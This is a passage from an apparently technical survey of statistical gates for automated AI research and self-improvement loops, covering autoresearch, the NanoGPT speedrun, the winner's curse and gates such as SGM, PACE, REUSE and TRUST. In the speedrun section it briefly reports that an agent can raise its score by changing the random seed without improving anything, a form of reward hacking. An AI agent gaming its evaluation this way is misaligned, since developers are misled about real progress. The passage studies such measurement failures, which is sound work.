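The judge prefers A to B for its accuracy and clarity, B to C for its accuracy and brevity, and C to A for its clarity and brevity. A developer who starts with C will promote B, then A, then C again. Each decision follows the judge's standard, so asking more questions would only make the developer more confident in each step.

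Hamm and Zhang also prove that a gate cannot cycle if it requires a single numerical score to rise by more than the measurement error. A win rate against one fixed baseline is such a score, but as with Zen, the choice of baseline can change which version looks better. If C is the baseline, B beats it and A loses to it, although the judge prefers A to B.

The proof shows that cycles are possible but doesn't show how often real judges produce them. A judge that bases its choices mostly on accuracy would rarely produce one, and the risk is greater when versions improve in one quality but get worse in another. Developers can look for cycles by having the judge compare each candidate with several older versions as well as the incumbent. In the example, this check would reveal the cycle at the second promotion, because A beats the incumbent B but loses to C, the version that B replaced.

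## Automated research that keeps whatever scores better

Most automated research loops rely on a single score and ignore its measurement error. An AI agent proposes a change, the loop scores the changed version, and the change stays if it beats the incumbent. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, write the rule for round t as

H_{t+1} = whichever of H_t and its candidates has the highest Ŝ,

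where H_t is the incumbent. The hat on Ŝ marks it as a measured score, which may differ from the true one. This rule is cheap and often produces good systems, but the measured score can be a poor guide to how good they are.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released the best-known loop of this kind, *autoresearch*, in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). It gives a coding agent a short program that trains a small language model on one graphics processor. The agent may edit only the file that contains the model and its training procedure. A second file prepares the data and computes the score, and a person writes the agent's instructions in a third.

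Every version trains for exactly five minutes. The score is the number of bits per byte the trained model needs to encode text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in a two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, Karpathy's larger training project.

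The evidence for this transfer is good. Karpathy repeated the new training run five times, and the models averaged 0.2690 on the tests, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2. Seven runs of the previous version averaged 0.2571, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. If the new runs varied as much, the improvement over the previous version is nearly four times its standard error. The new models achieved this despite training on about 8% less text.

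That supports the 20 changes as a group, but some of them may do nothing. Suppose none of the 700 changes had any effect, so that scores differed only by chance. The first change would still have a 1/2 chance of beating the starting version, the second a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier results, and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 is about 6, so the agent would have kept about six useless changes on average.

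Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for better models and settings that companies have used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. In a second round, the agent wrote new model components, some of which helped, and the time fell to 1.65 hours, according to a forum exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026). However, the agent's ability to invent new components doesn't make a five-minute measurement more accurate.

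### The NanoGPT speedrun

In that second round, Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 on validation text as fast as possible. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. Contestants have made training 31 times faster, according to METR (2026).

The contest has a much stricter standard for accepting results than autoresearch. To set a record under the rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, contestants must repeat their training run enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

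djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes an attempt from May 2026. Ten runs of the incumbent took 80.40 seconds on average and reached a loss of 3.27941. Ten runs of the new version took 79.85 seconds and reached 3.27865. The time saved is more than seven times its standard error. If the new version's true average loss were 3.28, ten runs would average 3.27865 or less only about 0.14% of the time. The attempt therefore meets the contest's standard for both speed and loss.

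djdumpling gives the same 0.14% as the evidence that the new version's loss is lower than the incumbent's, but the figure fits only the comparison with 3.28. The difference between the two versions is 1.3 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large about 10% of the time. A contest that cares about this difference needs another rule. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, for example, requires a gain of at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss) over the previous record, also at the 1% level, according to its guide to *record submissions*.

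In the speedrun, the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation σ of about 0.0014. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the 5% level, a tester needs about 12.4 × (σ/δ)² runs of each version:

| True reduction in loss | Runs of each version | Chance that the better version wins with one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0028 | 4 | 92% |
| 0.0014 | 13 | 76% |
| 0.0007 | 50 | 64% |
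| 0.00035 | 200 | 57% |
| 0.00014 | 1,240 | 53% |

The last column applies to a loop that trains each version once. With noise of this size, the loop would reject a gain of 0.0007 about 36% of the time and accept a loss of the same size just as often. Fifty runs of each version would prevent most of these errors, but autoresearch would then need a whole night for each decision.

Testing each model on more text or more questions doesn't solve this problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the *seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the data. The results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, because that error bar covers only the choice of test questions. A lucky seed is a real advantage if developers release the model they tested, but the luck disappears with the next run if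 they keep the training code instead, as autoresearch does.

An agent can also exploit this luck by changing the seed, which *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists among the known ways for a loop to raise its score without improving anything. The speedrun's optimizer track, where contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, therefore requires results to clear a noise threshold. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs on this track, and the better one reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

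Some of the changes the agents had kept were harmful. They tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had one agent prune its best version and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps. Stockfish routinely uses simplification tests to remove unneeded parts, but a loop that only selects for a better score gives agents no reason to look for parts they could remove.

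### Why the best of several candidates disappoints

A loop that keeps the best of several candidates is also subject to the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size and measure it in language models that rewrite their own instructions.

In each round, or *generation*, the model writes K candidate instructions. The loop tests them and the incumbent on the same n tasks, the *selection set*. For candidate k,

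measured gain = Δ_k + c + η_k.

Here Δ_k is the candidate's true gain over the incumbent, and η_k is its own luck on these tasks. The error c is the same for all candidates because the loop compares them with the same incumbent. If the incumbent happens to do badly on the selection set, every candidate's gain looks larger than it is. Hu and Tang assume that all three quantities follow bell curves. The true gains have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the candidates' luck has standard deviation e.

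The shared error can't affect which candidate scores highest. That depends on the differences between candidates, and the share of their variance that is real is

h² = s² / (s² + e²).

Animal breeders use the same quantity, called heritability. Suppose a farmer breeds from animals that are 10 kilograms heavier than the herd's average, and 30% of the variance in weight is heritable. Their offspring will be about 3 kilograms heavier than average. The *breeder's equation* is

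R = h² S,

where S is the lead of the selected parents and R is the lead that their offspring keep. In a research loop, S is the winner's measured lead over the average candidate of its generation, and R is the part of that lead that is real.

The more candidates there are, the larger the winner's measured lead. On average it is κ√(s² + e²), where κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The part that isn't real is the winner's curse:

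average overstatement = (1 − h²) κ √(s² + e²).

For example, suppose four candidates have true gains with a standard deviation of 3 points. If luck shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 6 points on 16 tasks, that standard deviation falls to 1.5 points on 256 tasks.

| | 16 tasks | 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real share of the variance, h² | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | 6.9 points | 3.5 points |
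| Winner's true lead | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Overstatement | 5.5 points | 0.7 points |

If the average candidate is 5 points worse than the incumbent, the top scorer of four candidates on 16 tasks will, on average, appear 1.9 points better than the incumbent but actually be 3.6 points worse, an overstatement of 5.5 points. If the candidates are tested on 256 tasks, the top scorer will appear 1.5 points worse on average, so the loop will usually reject it. Writing sixteen candidates instead of four would raise the overstatement on 16 tasks to 9.5 points.

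The bias is even larger among the candidates that pass, as with Stockfish's accepted changes. A single candidate that is truly one standard error worse passes about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is on average 1.5 standard errors too high.

### Most rewrites made things worse

Hu and Tang ran their loops mainly with small open models from the Qwen family. The models worked on one of three benchmarks, sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the loop showed the model four of its mistakes, the model wrote four new instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang measured each version's accuracy on 600 tasks that were not used for selection.

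The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lost 0.2 to 13.5 points. With 16 selection tasks, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real. The formula predicted this share with a typical error of 6 percentage points, or 3 when Hu and Tang replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of gains.

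Other loops make better proposals, but these also get worse as the loop runs. *Rehearse* (2026) examined the logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published methods. In the first two rounds, 70% of the agents' changes improved the score, with an average gain of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% improved it, with an average gain of 0.3%. A loop therefore needs more precise measurements the longer it runs.

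Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses and methods for their main experiment before the first run. The table gives averages over eight runs for each combination of task, model and selection set. The *excess* is the final version's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the 600 held-out tasks.

| Task and model size | True gain, 16 tasks | Excess, 16 tasks | True gain, 256 tasks | Excess, 256 tasks |
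|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the score on 16 tasks rose by 12.5 points during the run while the true accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set also led to clearly better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two benchmarks, where few rewrites helped.

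### A lucky incumbent

When a loop reuses its selection set, the incumbent's luck affects every later comparison. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% happens to score 75% on the selection set. The loop will then reject a rewrite that has a true accuracy of 68% and scores 68%. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It can also happen in autoresearch if the agent compares new results with the recorded score of one lucky training run. Retraining the incumbent would correct that score, but rescoring an instruction on the same selection set would not help, because an instruction that suits those examples will do well on them every time.

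By generations 11 to 20, the incumbents chosen on 16 tasks had accumulated an average excess of nearly 14 points. Hu and Tang also ran loops with 256 selection tasks and scored every candidate on the held-out tasks. In the first generation, 61% of the candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set. In generations 11 to 20, fewer than 2% did, although 16% had higher held-out accuracy. Most of those apparent improvements were smaller than the standard error of the held-out measurement, so lock-in may have done little harm.

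Lock-in also keeps out bad candidates. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new selection tasks for every generation, so that no incumbent could benefit from an earlier lucky score. The loop accepted twice as many changes, a larger share of them were harmful (39% instead of 25%), and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence, with only three runs per condition, but it suggests that an incumbent's lucky score accidentally makes the selection test stricter.

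### Stricter gates did not produce better systems

The main experiment also compared keep-if-better with three other gates, including the sign test on discordant items with a limit of 5%. Another gate, *select-then-confirm*, chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

The remaining gate used pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and accepted a candidate only if the best estimate of its true gain was positive. If the candidates' errors are independent, the measured gain must exceed −μe²/s². In the example above, where the average candidate is 5 points worse than the incumbent, the required gain would be 20 points on 16 tasks and 1.25 points on 256.

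The table combines the four settings, with 32 runs for each gate and size. A promotion counts as harmful if held-out accuracy fell. That measurement has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, so some promotions counted as harmful may have been harmless.

| Gate | True gain, 16 tasks | Promotions (harmful), 16 tasks | True gain, 64 tasks | Promotions (harmful), 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 7.2 | 69 (19) | 9.3 | 111 (34) |
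| Sign test | 2.0 | 3 (0) | 7.7 | 28 (5) |
| Select-then-confirm | 5.6 | 31 (5) | 8.6 | 60 (16) |
| Pilot-based gate | 5.0 | 50 (15) | 8.1 | 82 (25) |

Keep-if-better made more harmful promotions than any other method but still ended with the best instructions on average. With 16 tasks, the sign test made no harmful promotions, but it promoted only three candidates in 32 runs and missed most of the available gain. The pilot-based gate ended 2.1 points behind keep-if-better, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead, so any average benefit from the gate in these settings is probably small.

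When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh sets of 16 tasks, each decision was worth 0.77 points more under the pilot-based gate than under keep-if-better. Lock-in could explain why this advantage disappeared over whole runs, since the incumbent's lucky score already kept out many bad candidates, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their runs with 2,000 tasks. Keeping the best candidate gained 7.04 points on average, and a gate with a strict correction for the number of tests gained 2.35. Their own gate gained 7.02, and one modelled on PACE, a test that allows results to be checked at any time, gained 6.45. Hu and Tang tried PACE only on single decisions.

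Hu and Tang's result covers only short instructions for small models, on tasks whose answers a program can mark. It doesn't cover programming or agent tasks. The starting point probably matters more than these limits. A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so a gate that rejects the first good rewrite misses a large gain. They also started some loops from a competent instruction, but tested only the keep-if-better rule there. With 16 tasks, the measured gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. A gate that rejected everything would have done about as well. Stricter gates may therefore be more useful for mature systems, where most of the easy gains are gone.

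### Having a good system and knowing how good it is

A loop can produce a good system but badly misestimate its quality. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that improves instructions, on TREC with the same evaluation budget and two sizes of validation set. It collected 91 versions with 16 validation tasks but only nine with 256. The final versions were about equally good, with true gains of 18.5 points for the small set and 19.0 for the large one, but the measured gains were 45.0 and 17.0. The small set allowed enough extra searching to find a similarly good version despite its poorer measurements.

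A developer can get a better estimate of the gain by scoring the starting and final versions on tasks that the loop never used. With 64 such tasks, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as Hu and Tang's loops used for selection with 16 tasks. In their experiments, this removed the average bias of nearly 11 points and reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so 64 tasks are enough to reveal a greatly inflated gain but not to reliably distinguish a modest gain from none. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

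Developers need such an estimate to decide when to stop, for example. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that promoted five changes in a row to a system that already scored 0.88 out of 1. The middle ones were real improvements, but the last two were no better than chance, and the final gain was only 0.01. The loop stopped because it ran out of kinds of error to work on. Stopping it once new gains were within the noise might have preserved more of the improvement.

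Even an accurate estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test. Xia and colleagues studied loops that improve an agent's *harness* (the prompts, tools and control program around a language model). On office tasks from other benchmarks, earlier methods kept little of their measured gain, and several ended with a harness that scored below the original. Xia and colleagues' loop first scores the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure the noise. It then rejects any candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than that noise, and any change that mentions particular test tasks. It gained 6.0 points on the command-line tasks it used for selection and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified (a benchmark of bugs in real software), which the loop had never used.

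## Gates that limit false promotions over a whole run

A loop that keeps whatever scores better requires very little evidence for each promotion. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the opposite extreme, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

### From proof to test

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its surroundings, and its goal. It rewrites itself when it finds a proof that switching to some new code now is better than keeping the old code. Keeping the old code includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite.

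The machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, which in practice is nearly all of them. For example, nobody can derive from axioms that a lower learning rate will make a particular neural network more accurate.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test on newly drawn tasks. Its gate (SGM) has one error budget for the whole run. With a budget of 5%, the kth test may have at most a 5%/(k(k+1)) chance of a false promotion, which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … adds up to 1, these limits never total more than 5%, however long the run. The chance of any false promotion in the run is at most the sum of the chances in the separate tests, so it is also at most 5%. A failed test also uses up its share of the budget, and no candidate may alter the test or the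 record of the budget used.

The revised version of the paper no longer counts some of the original experiments as certified improvements, because the plotted error bounds don't support the promotions. In one of the new experiments, a program for calculating integrals adjusted its own settings over 40 rounds, and Wu and colleagues repeated the run 2,000 times. A gate that compared settings on only eight tasks made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of the runs. SGM made none, and its final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations as the eight-task gate. An ordinary 5% test of each promising candidate, with no error budget for the whole run, did just as well as SGM and needed slightly fewer evaluations.

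The budget made more difference in simulated runs with a mix of good, useless and harmful candidates. It cut the share of runs with a false promotion from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the promotions it prevented were of candidates exactly as good as the incumbent, and SGM's final performance was lower in all four settings. Later tests are hard to pass. For example, a real gain of one size had a 29% chance of passing at a limit of 5%, but less than a 5% chance at the limit for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test is capped, a gate of this kind will eventually stop promoting anything.

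SGM was also tested on a real neural network, though only for two decisions. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, beat the incumbent on 3,941 of 25,000 randomly drawn images and lost on 954, so it was promoted. The second started from the promoted network and had looked 0.4 points better during development. It won on 401 images and lost on 405, and the gate rejected it.

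### Evidence as a bet

Many newer gates measure evidence with *e-values*, which are easiest to understand as the winnings of a gambler. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the discordant items, each time staking half of the money on the candidate. A win for the candidate multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Here is a run in which the candidate loses only the third item:

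| Discordant item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler has at most one dollar on average at any point. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in twenty, because if it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would have more than one dollar on average. A tester can therefore check the total after every item and promote the candidate once the total reaches $20, and a candidate that is no better than the incumbent will have at most a 5% chance of being promoted.

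The size of the stake affects which candidates can pass. The factors 1.5 and 0.5 are those Wald's SPRT would use to compare a candidate that wins 75% of the discordant items with one that wins 50%. A single loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so in the long run the money grows only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the discordant items. A candidate with a true win rate of 60% is an improvement, but it has less than an even chance of ever reaching $20, however many tasks the tester has. Staking a fifth of the money would let it pass eventually, but a perfect candidate would then need 17 straight wins instead of eight.

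### PACE

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) turned this bet into a promotion gate. It stakes half of the money each time, promotes the candidate if the money reaches $20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. The 5% limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates on the same tasks, or reusing the tasks from round to round, invalidates even this per-decision limit.

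Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models whose prompts an agent kept rewriting. The gates used 40 school mathematics problems, and a promotion counted as false if accuracy on 120 other problems didn't rise. In the first experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, and deleting it was a large, real improvement. Keep-if-better promoted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE promoted only the deletion.

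In the second experiment no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next:

| Model size (parameters) | Promotions per run, keep-if-better | Share false | Change in accuracy, keep-if-better | Promotions per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

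These counts make keep-if-better look more harmful than it was. Only the smallest model clearly got worse, and the largest model's accuracy didn't change even though all of its promotions counted as false. A check on 120 problems also misses many small gains, and ties count as false promotions. Still, a loop that rewrites its prompt 13 times without improving is a nuisance to maintain, and this kind of control is a good way to detect the problem. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) recommends it for self-improvement loops in general. The paper suggests running the loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that can't help, and measuring how much it appears to gain.

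An ordinary paired test of fixed length avoided the useless promotions about as well as PACE. Both tests have low statistical power with 40 problems. To reach $20, a candidate must win at least eight more problems than it loses, a measured gain of 20 points on the full set. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that deleting it gained about 18 points, PACE's runs gained 14 points on average, compared with 18 for keep-if-better.

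### Older answers to the reuse problem

SGM avoids the reuse problem by drawing new tasks for every test, which many developers don't have the resources to do. Statisticians were studying how to reuse a test set safely long before language-model agents existed.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) puts a program between the analyst and the *holdout*, the data set aside for checking results. The analyst works freely on the training data. The program compares each training result with the holdout result. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the program returns the holdout result with random noise added. An analyst who rarely overfits learns so little about the holdout that they can use it to check a very large number of results.

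The second method is a counting argument. Suppose an analyst has received ten yes-or-no answers from the holdout. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and each leads to one next test. If each of those tests has at most a 5%/1,024 chance of misleading the analyst on fresh data, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. The next test is therefore valid at 5%, even though the analyst has used the data ten times.

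In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied a similar argument to machine-learning competitions, where participants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on the same hidden labels. They showed how a participant can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the subject. The participant submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote should score about 61% on the leaderboard and 50% on any other labels.

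The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A score can rise by that margin only so many times before it reaches the maximum, which keeps the number of possible score histories small. The Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values under a version of the attack adapted to it. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, but that contest had little overfitting to correct. The scores it shows still leak some information, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits them.

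Blum and Hardt think their result helps explain why reusing a test set often does little damage. People who use it only to check whether their latest version is much better than the last one are effectively running the Ladder. A loop that keeps every tiny improvement doesn't have this protection.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues based their gate, REUSE, on the counting argument. They draw a set of test tasks before the run and use it in every round. The *proposer*, the model that writes the candidates, works from other data. After each round it learns only which candidate, if any, was promoted.

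The candidates in any round can then depend on the test tasks only through the earlier decisions. For each possible list of those decisions, one could in principle write down the next candidates without looking at the test, so an ordinary sign test comparing any of them with its incumbent is valid. The only remaining problem is the number of possible comparisons.

Suppose there are K candidates per round, and p promotions have happened before round t. Those promotions could have fallen in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. Writing C(t−1, p) for the number of ways to choose the rounds, that makes C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories, each with K new candidates to test. REUSE gives each comparison the limit

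δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the budget for the run. The first two factors divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions, in the same way as SGM's schedule. Half of δ goes to the sign test. The other half pays for a lower bound on the candidate's gain, and these bounds add up to a guaranteed minimum for the whole run, which the proposer doesn't see either.

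Take a test of 10,000 tasks, with candidate and incumbent disagreeing on 10% of them. There is one candidate per round, the run has reached round 10 after two promotions, and the budget is 5%. Then

δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36), or about one in a million.

Sun and colleagues' formula for the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect, with d for the rate of disagreement and n for the number of tasks, gives

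√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n) = √(2 × 0.1 × 14.46 / 10,000) = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. "Reliably" is a little generous, because the formula describes very large tests. Here the sign test requires about 578 wins in 1,000 disagreements, a measured gain of about 1.6 points. A candidate with a true gain of 1.7 points would pass about two times in three, and it would take about 2.1 points to pass 95% of the time. An ordinary 5% test would be satisfied with a measured gain of about half a point.

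The requirement rises slowly after that, because it depends on the logarithm of δ. In round 200 of a run with eight candidates per round and three promotions so far, δ is about 10^−17, and the requirement is still only 2.8 points.

The classification experiment described earlier tested REUSE in runs of this size. The task was to predict the type of forest on a piece of land, using the public dataset Covertype. Sun and colleagues ran each gate 30 times with each size of test set and checked every promotion on 50,000 other examples.

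| Gate | Promotions per run, 2,000 examples (false in 30 runs) | True gain, points | Promotions per run, 10,000 examples (false in 30 runs) | True gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best | 13.0 (75) | 7.04 | 14.2 (71) | 7.19 |
| 5% test of each candidate | 6.4 (4) | 6.45 | 8.1 (3) | 7.23 |
| 5% divided equally among all tests | 1.3 (0) | 2.35 | 6.5 (0) | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 (0) | 7.02 | 5.9 (0) | 7.19 |

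REUSE made no false promotions and lost almost nothing in the final result. The first gate made nearly as many false promotions with 10,000 test examples as with 2,000.

The experiment is weaker evidence that reuse itself was causing false promotions. The gate that divided the budget equally ignores reuse and made no false promotions either, and the plain 5% test made only four in about 190. Equal division's poor result with 2,000 examples is also odd, since REUSE's limits are stricter from the seventh round at the latest. Perhaps REUSE's early promotions led the search towards better programs, but the experiment did not test this.

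REUSE's guarantee depends on keeping the test set out of the search entirely. A public benchmark that the proposer saw in training wouldn't qualify, and neither would a private one if a developer looks at the scores halfway through a run and adjusts the proposer.

### TRUST

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) accept that a long run will include some bad promotions, but keep their expected share within a budget. Their gate, TRUST, also has a non-inferiority margin, and a promotion is bad if the new version is worse by that margin or more.

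Each round uses part of that budget, and the limit for the round's test is that part multiplied by one more than the number of promotions so far. In the main experiment, the budget is 30% over 30 rounds, or 1% per round if divided evenly. The first promotion therefore has to pass at 1%, which means turning $1 into $100. After four promotions the limit is 5%, and turning $1 into $20 is enough. TRUST can relax the limit because a bad fifth promotion makes up at most a fifth of the total. A 5% chance of a bad fifth promotion therefore uses one percentage point of the budget, the same as a 1% chance of a bad first promotion.

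A language model can allocate more of the error budget to candidates that look promising. Its mistakes waste some of that budget but can't break the limit on false promotions, because TRUST fixes the amount for each test before the test begins.

Gao and colleagues compared gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), DROP (reading with arithmetic) and APPS (programming). They tested two models on each benchmark, which gave six settings, each with 200 validation tasks, 300 test tasks and five runs. The table shows the final gain in points and, in brackets, the share of promotions that brought no improvement on the test tasks. SGM-H is a version of Wu and colleagues' gate.

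| Setting | Keep-if-better | PACE | SGM-H | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 (65%) | 10.2 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 11.6 (10%) |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 (45%) | 26.4 (7%) | 5.8 (0%) | 27.7 (0%) |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 (35%) | 29.7 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 31.5 (0%) |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 (37%) | 13.2 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 17.2 (0%) |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 (41%) | 28.7 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 34.6 (0%) |
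| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 (50%) | 26.2 (0%) | 10.8 (0%) | 26.5 (7%) |
| Average | 23.6 (45.59%) | 22.4 (1.1%) | 2.8 (0%) | 24.8 (2.78%) |

SGM-H promoted three candidates across 30 runs, and another version of the same gate promoted none. The strict error budget for the run only partly explains this. SGM-H also uses a bound that doesn't account for how often the candidate and the current model agree. On 200 pass/fail tasks, with the 2.5% error limit of SGM's first test, this bound requires a measured gain of 19 percentage points. If the two models disagree on 20 tasks, a sign test with the same limit requires the candidate to win at least 15 of them, a gain of 5 points. Wu and colleagues used the sign test for their own neural network.

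TRUST's results are much better than its loose guarantee requires. The 10-point margin is nearly as large as TRUST's entire gain in the first setting, and the budget allows three promotions in ten to lose that much. A promotion that loses nine points doesn't count as bad. A 2021 study of updates to medical software, which Wu and colleagues cite as a forerunner, called the gradual decline from such losses "bio-creep".

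The margin also makes ties count as evidence for the candidate. TRUST bets against the hypothesis that the candidate is at least 10 points worse than the incumbent, and a tie is a better result than that hypothesis predicts on average. If the gate bets at half strength, each tie on a new task multiplies the money by about 1.06, so a candidate that gives exactly the same results as the incumbent would pass at the 1% limit after 86 tasks.

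TRUST's proposer, unlike REUSE's, receives feedback from earlier tests, so the gate has to correct for reuse, which it does by requiring a slightly better result on tasks that may have come up before. This correction works only if reuse inflates bad candidates' scores by at most 2 points, a limit that Gao and colleagues cannot derive from data. The limit may be too low, since Hu and Tang's keep-if-better loops ended up with incumbents that scored 7.2 points too high on a reused set of 64 tasks and 1.7 points too high on 256, although that isn't quite the same quantity. In the first setting, 23% of TRUST's promotions failed to bring an improvement when Gao and colleagues switched the correction off, and none failed when they tripled it.

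### Final scores

Hu and Tang found that stricter gates did not raise final scores, and most of these results match that finding. REUSE tied with keeping the best candidate. TRUST finished 1.2 points ahead of keep-if-better on average, but this lead is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, and TRUST was behind in two of the six settings.

The exception is *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which tests a gate for agents that edit their own written instructions. SAGE promotes an edit only if its wins significantly outnumber its losses, and it can count a loss more heavily than a win. It also rejects an edit that makes the agent fail too many tasks it could already do. Like PACE, it limits errors per decision, not over the whole run, as Hamm and Zhang note. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, on average 8.7 points above keep-if-better.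 Comparing wins and losses task by task, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points. The published scores have no error ranges, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the consistent lead across all 20 combinations is hard to dismiss.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that bad promotions did more damage on SAGE's benchmarks than on Covertype. On Covertype, a typical bad promotion did very little damage, and preventing 75 of them made no difference to the final program. On SAGE's benchmarks, the edits that keep-if-better accepted could do a lot of damage. On one set of office questions, they made the agent fail about 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and this was one of the two benchmarks where SAGE helped most.

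Final scores also matter less to a developer who deploys every promoted version. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the worst drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 points under keep-if-better and 0.05 under TRUST, and users would have used the worse version until a later one repaired the drop. On Covertype, REUSE needed about three changes to the program, instead of thirteen, to reach the same accuracy as keeping the best candidate, so there is far less to review.

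## Gates that check every category of task

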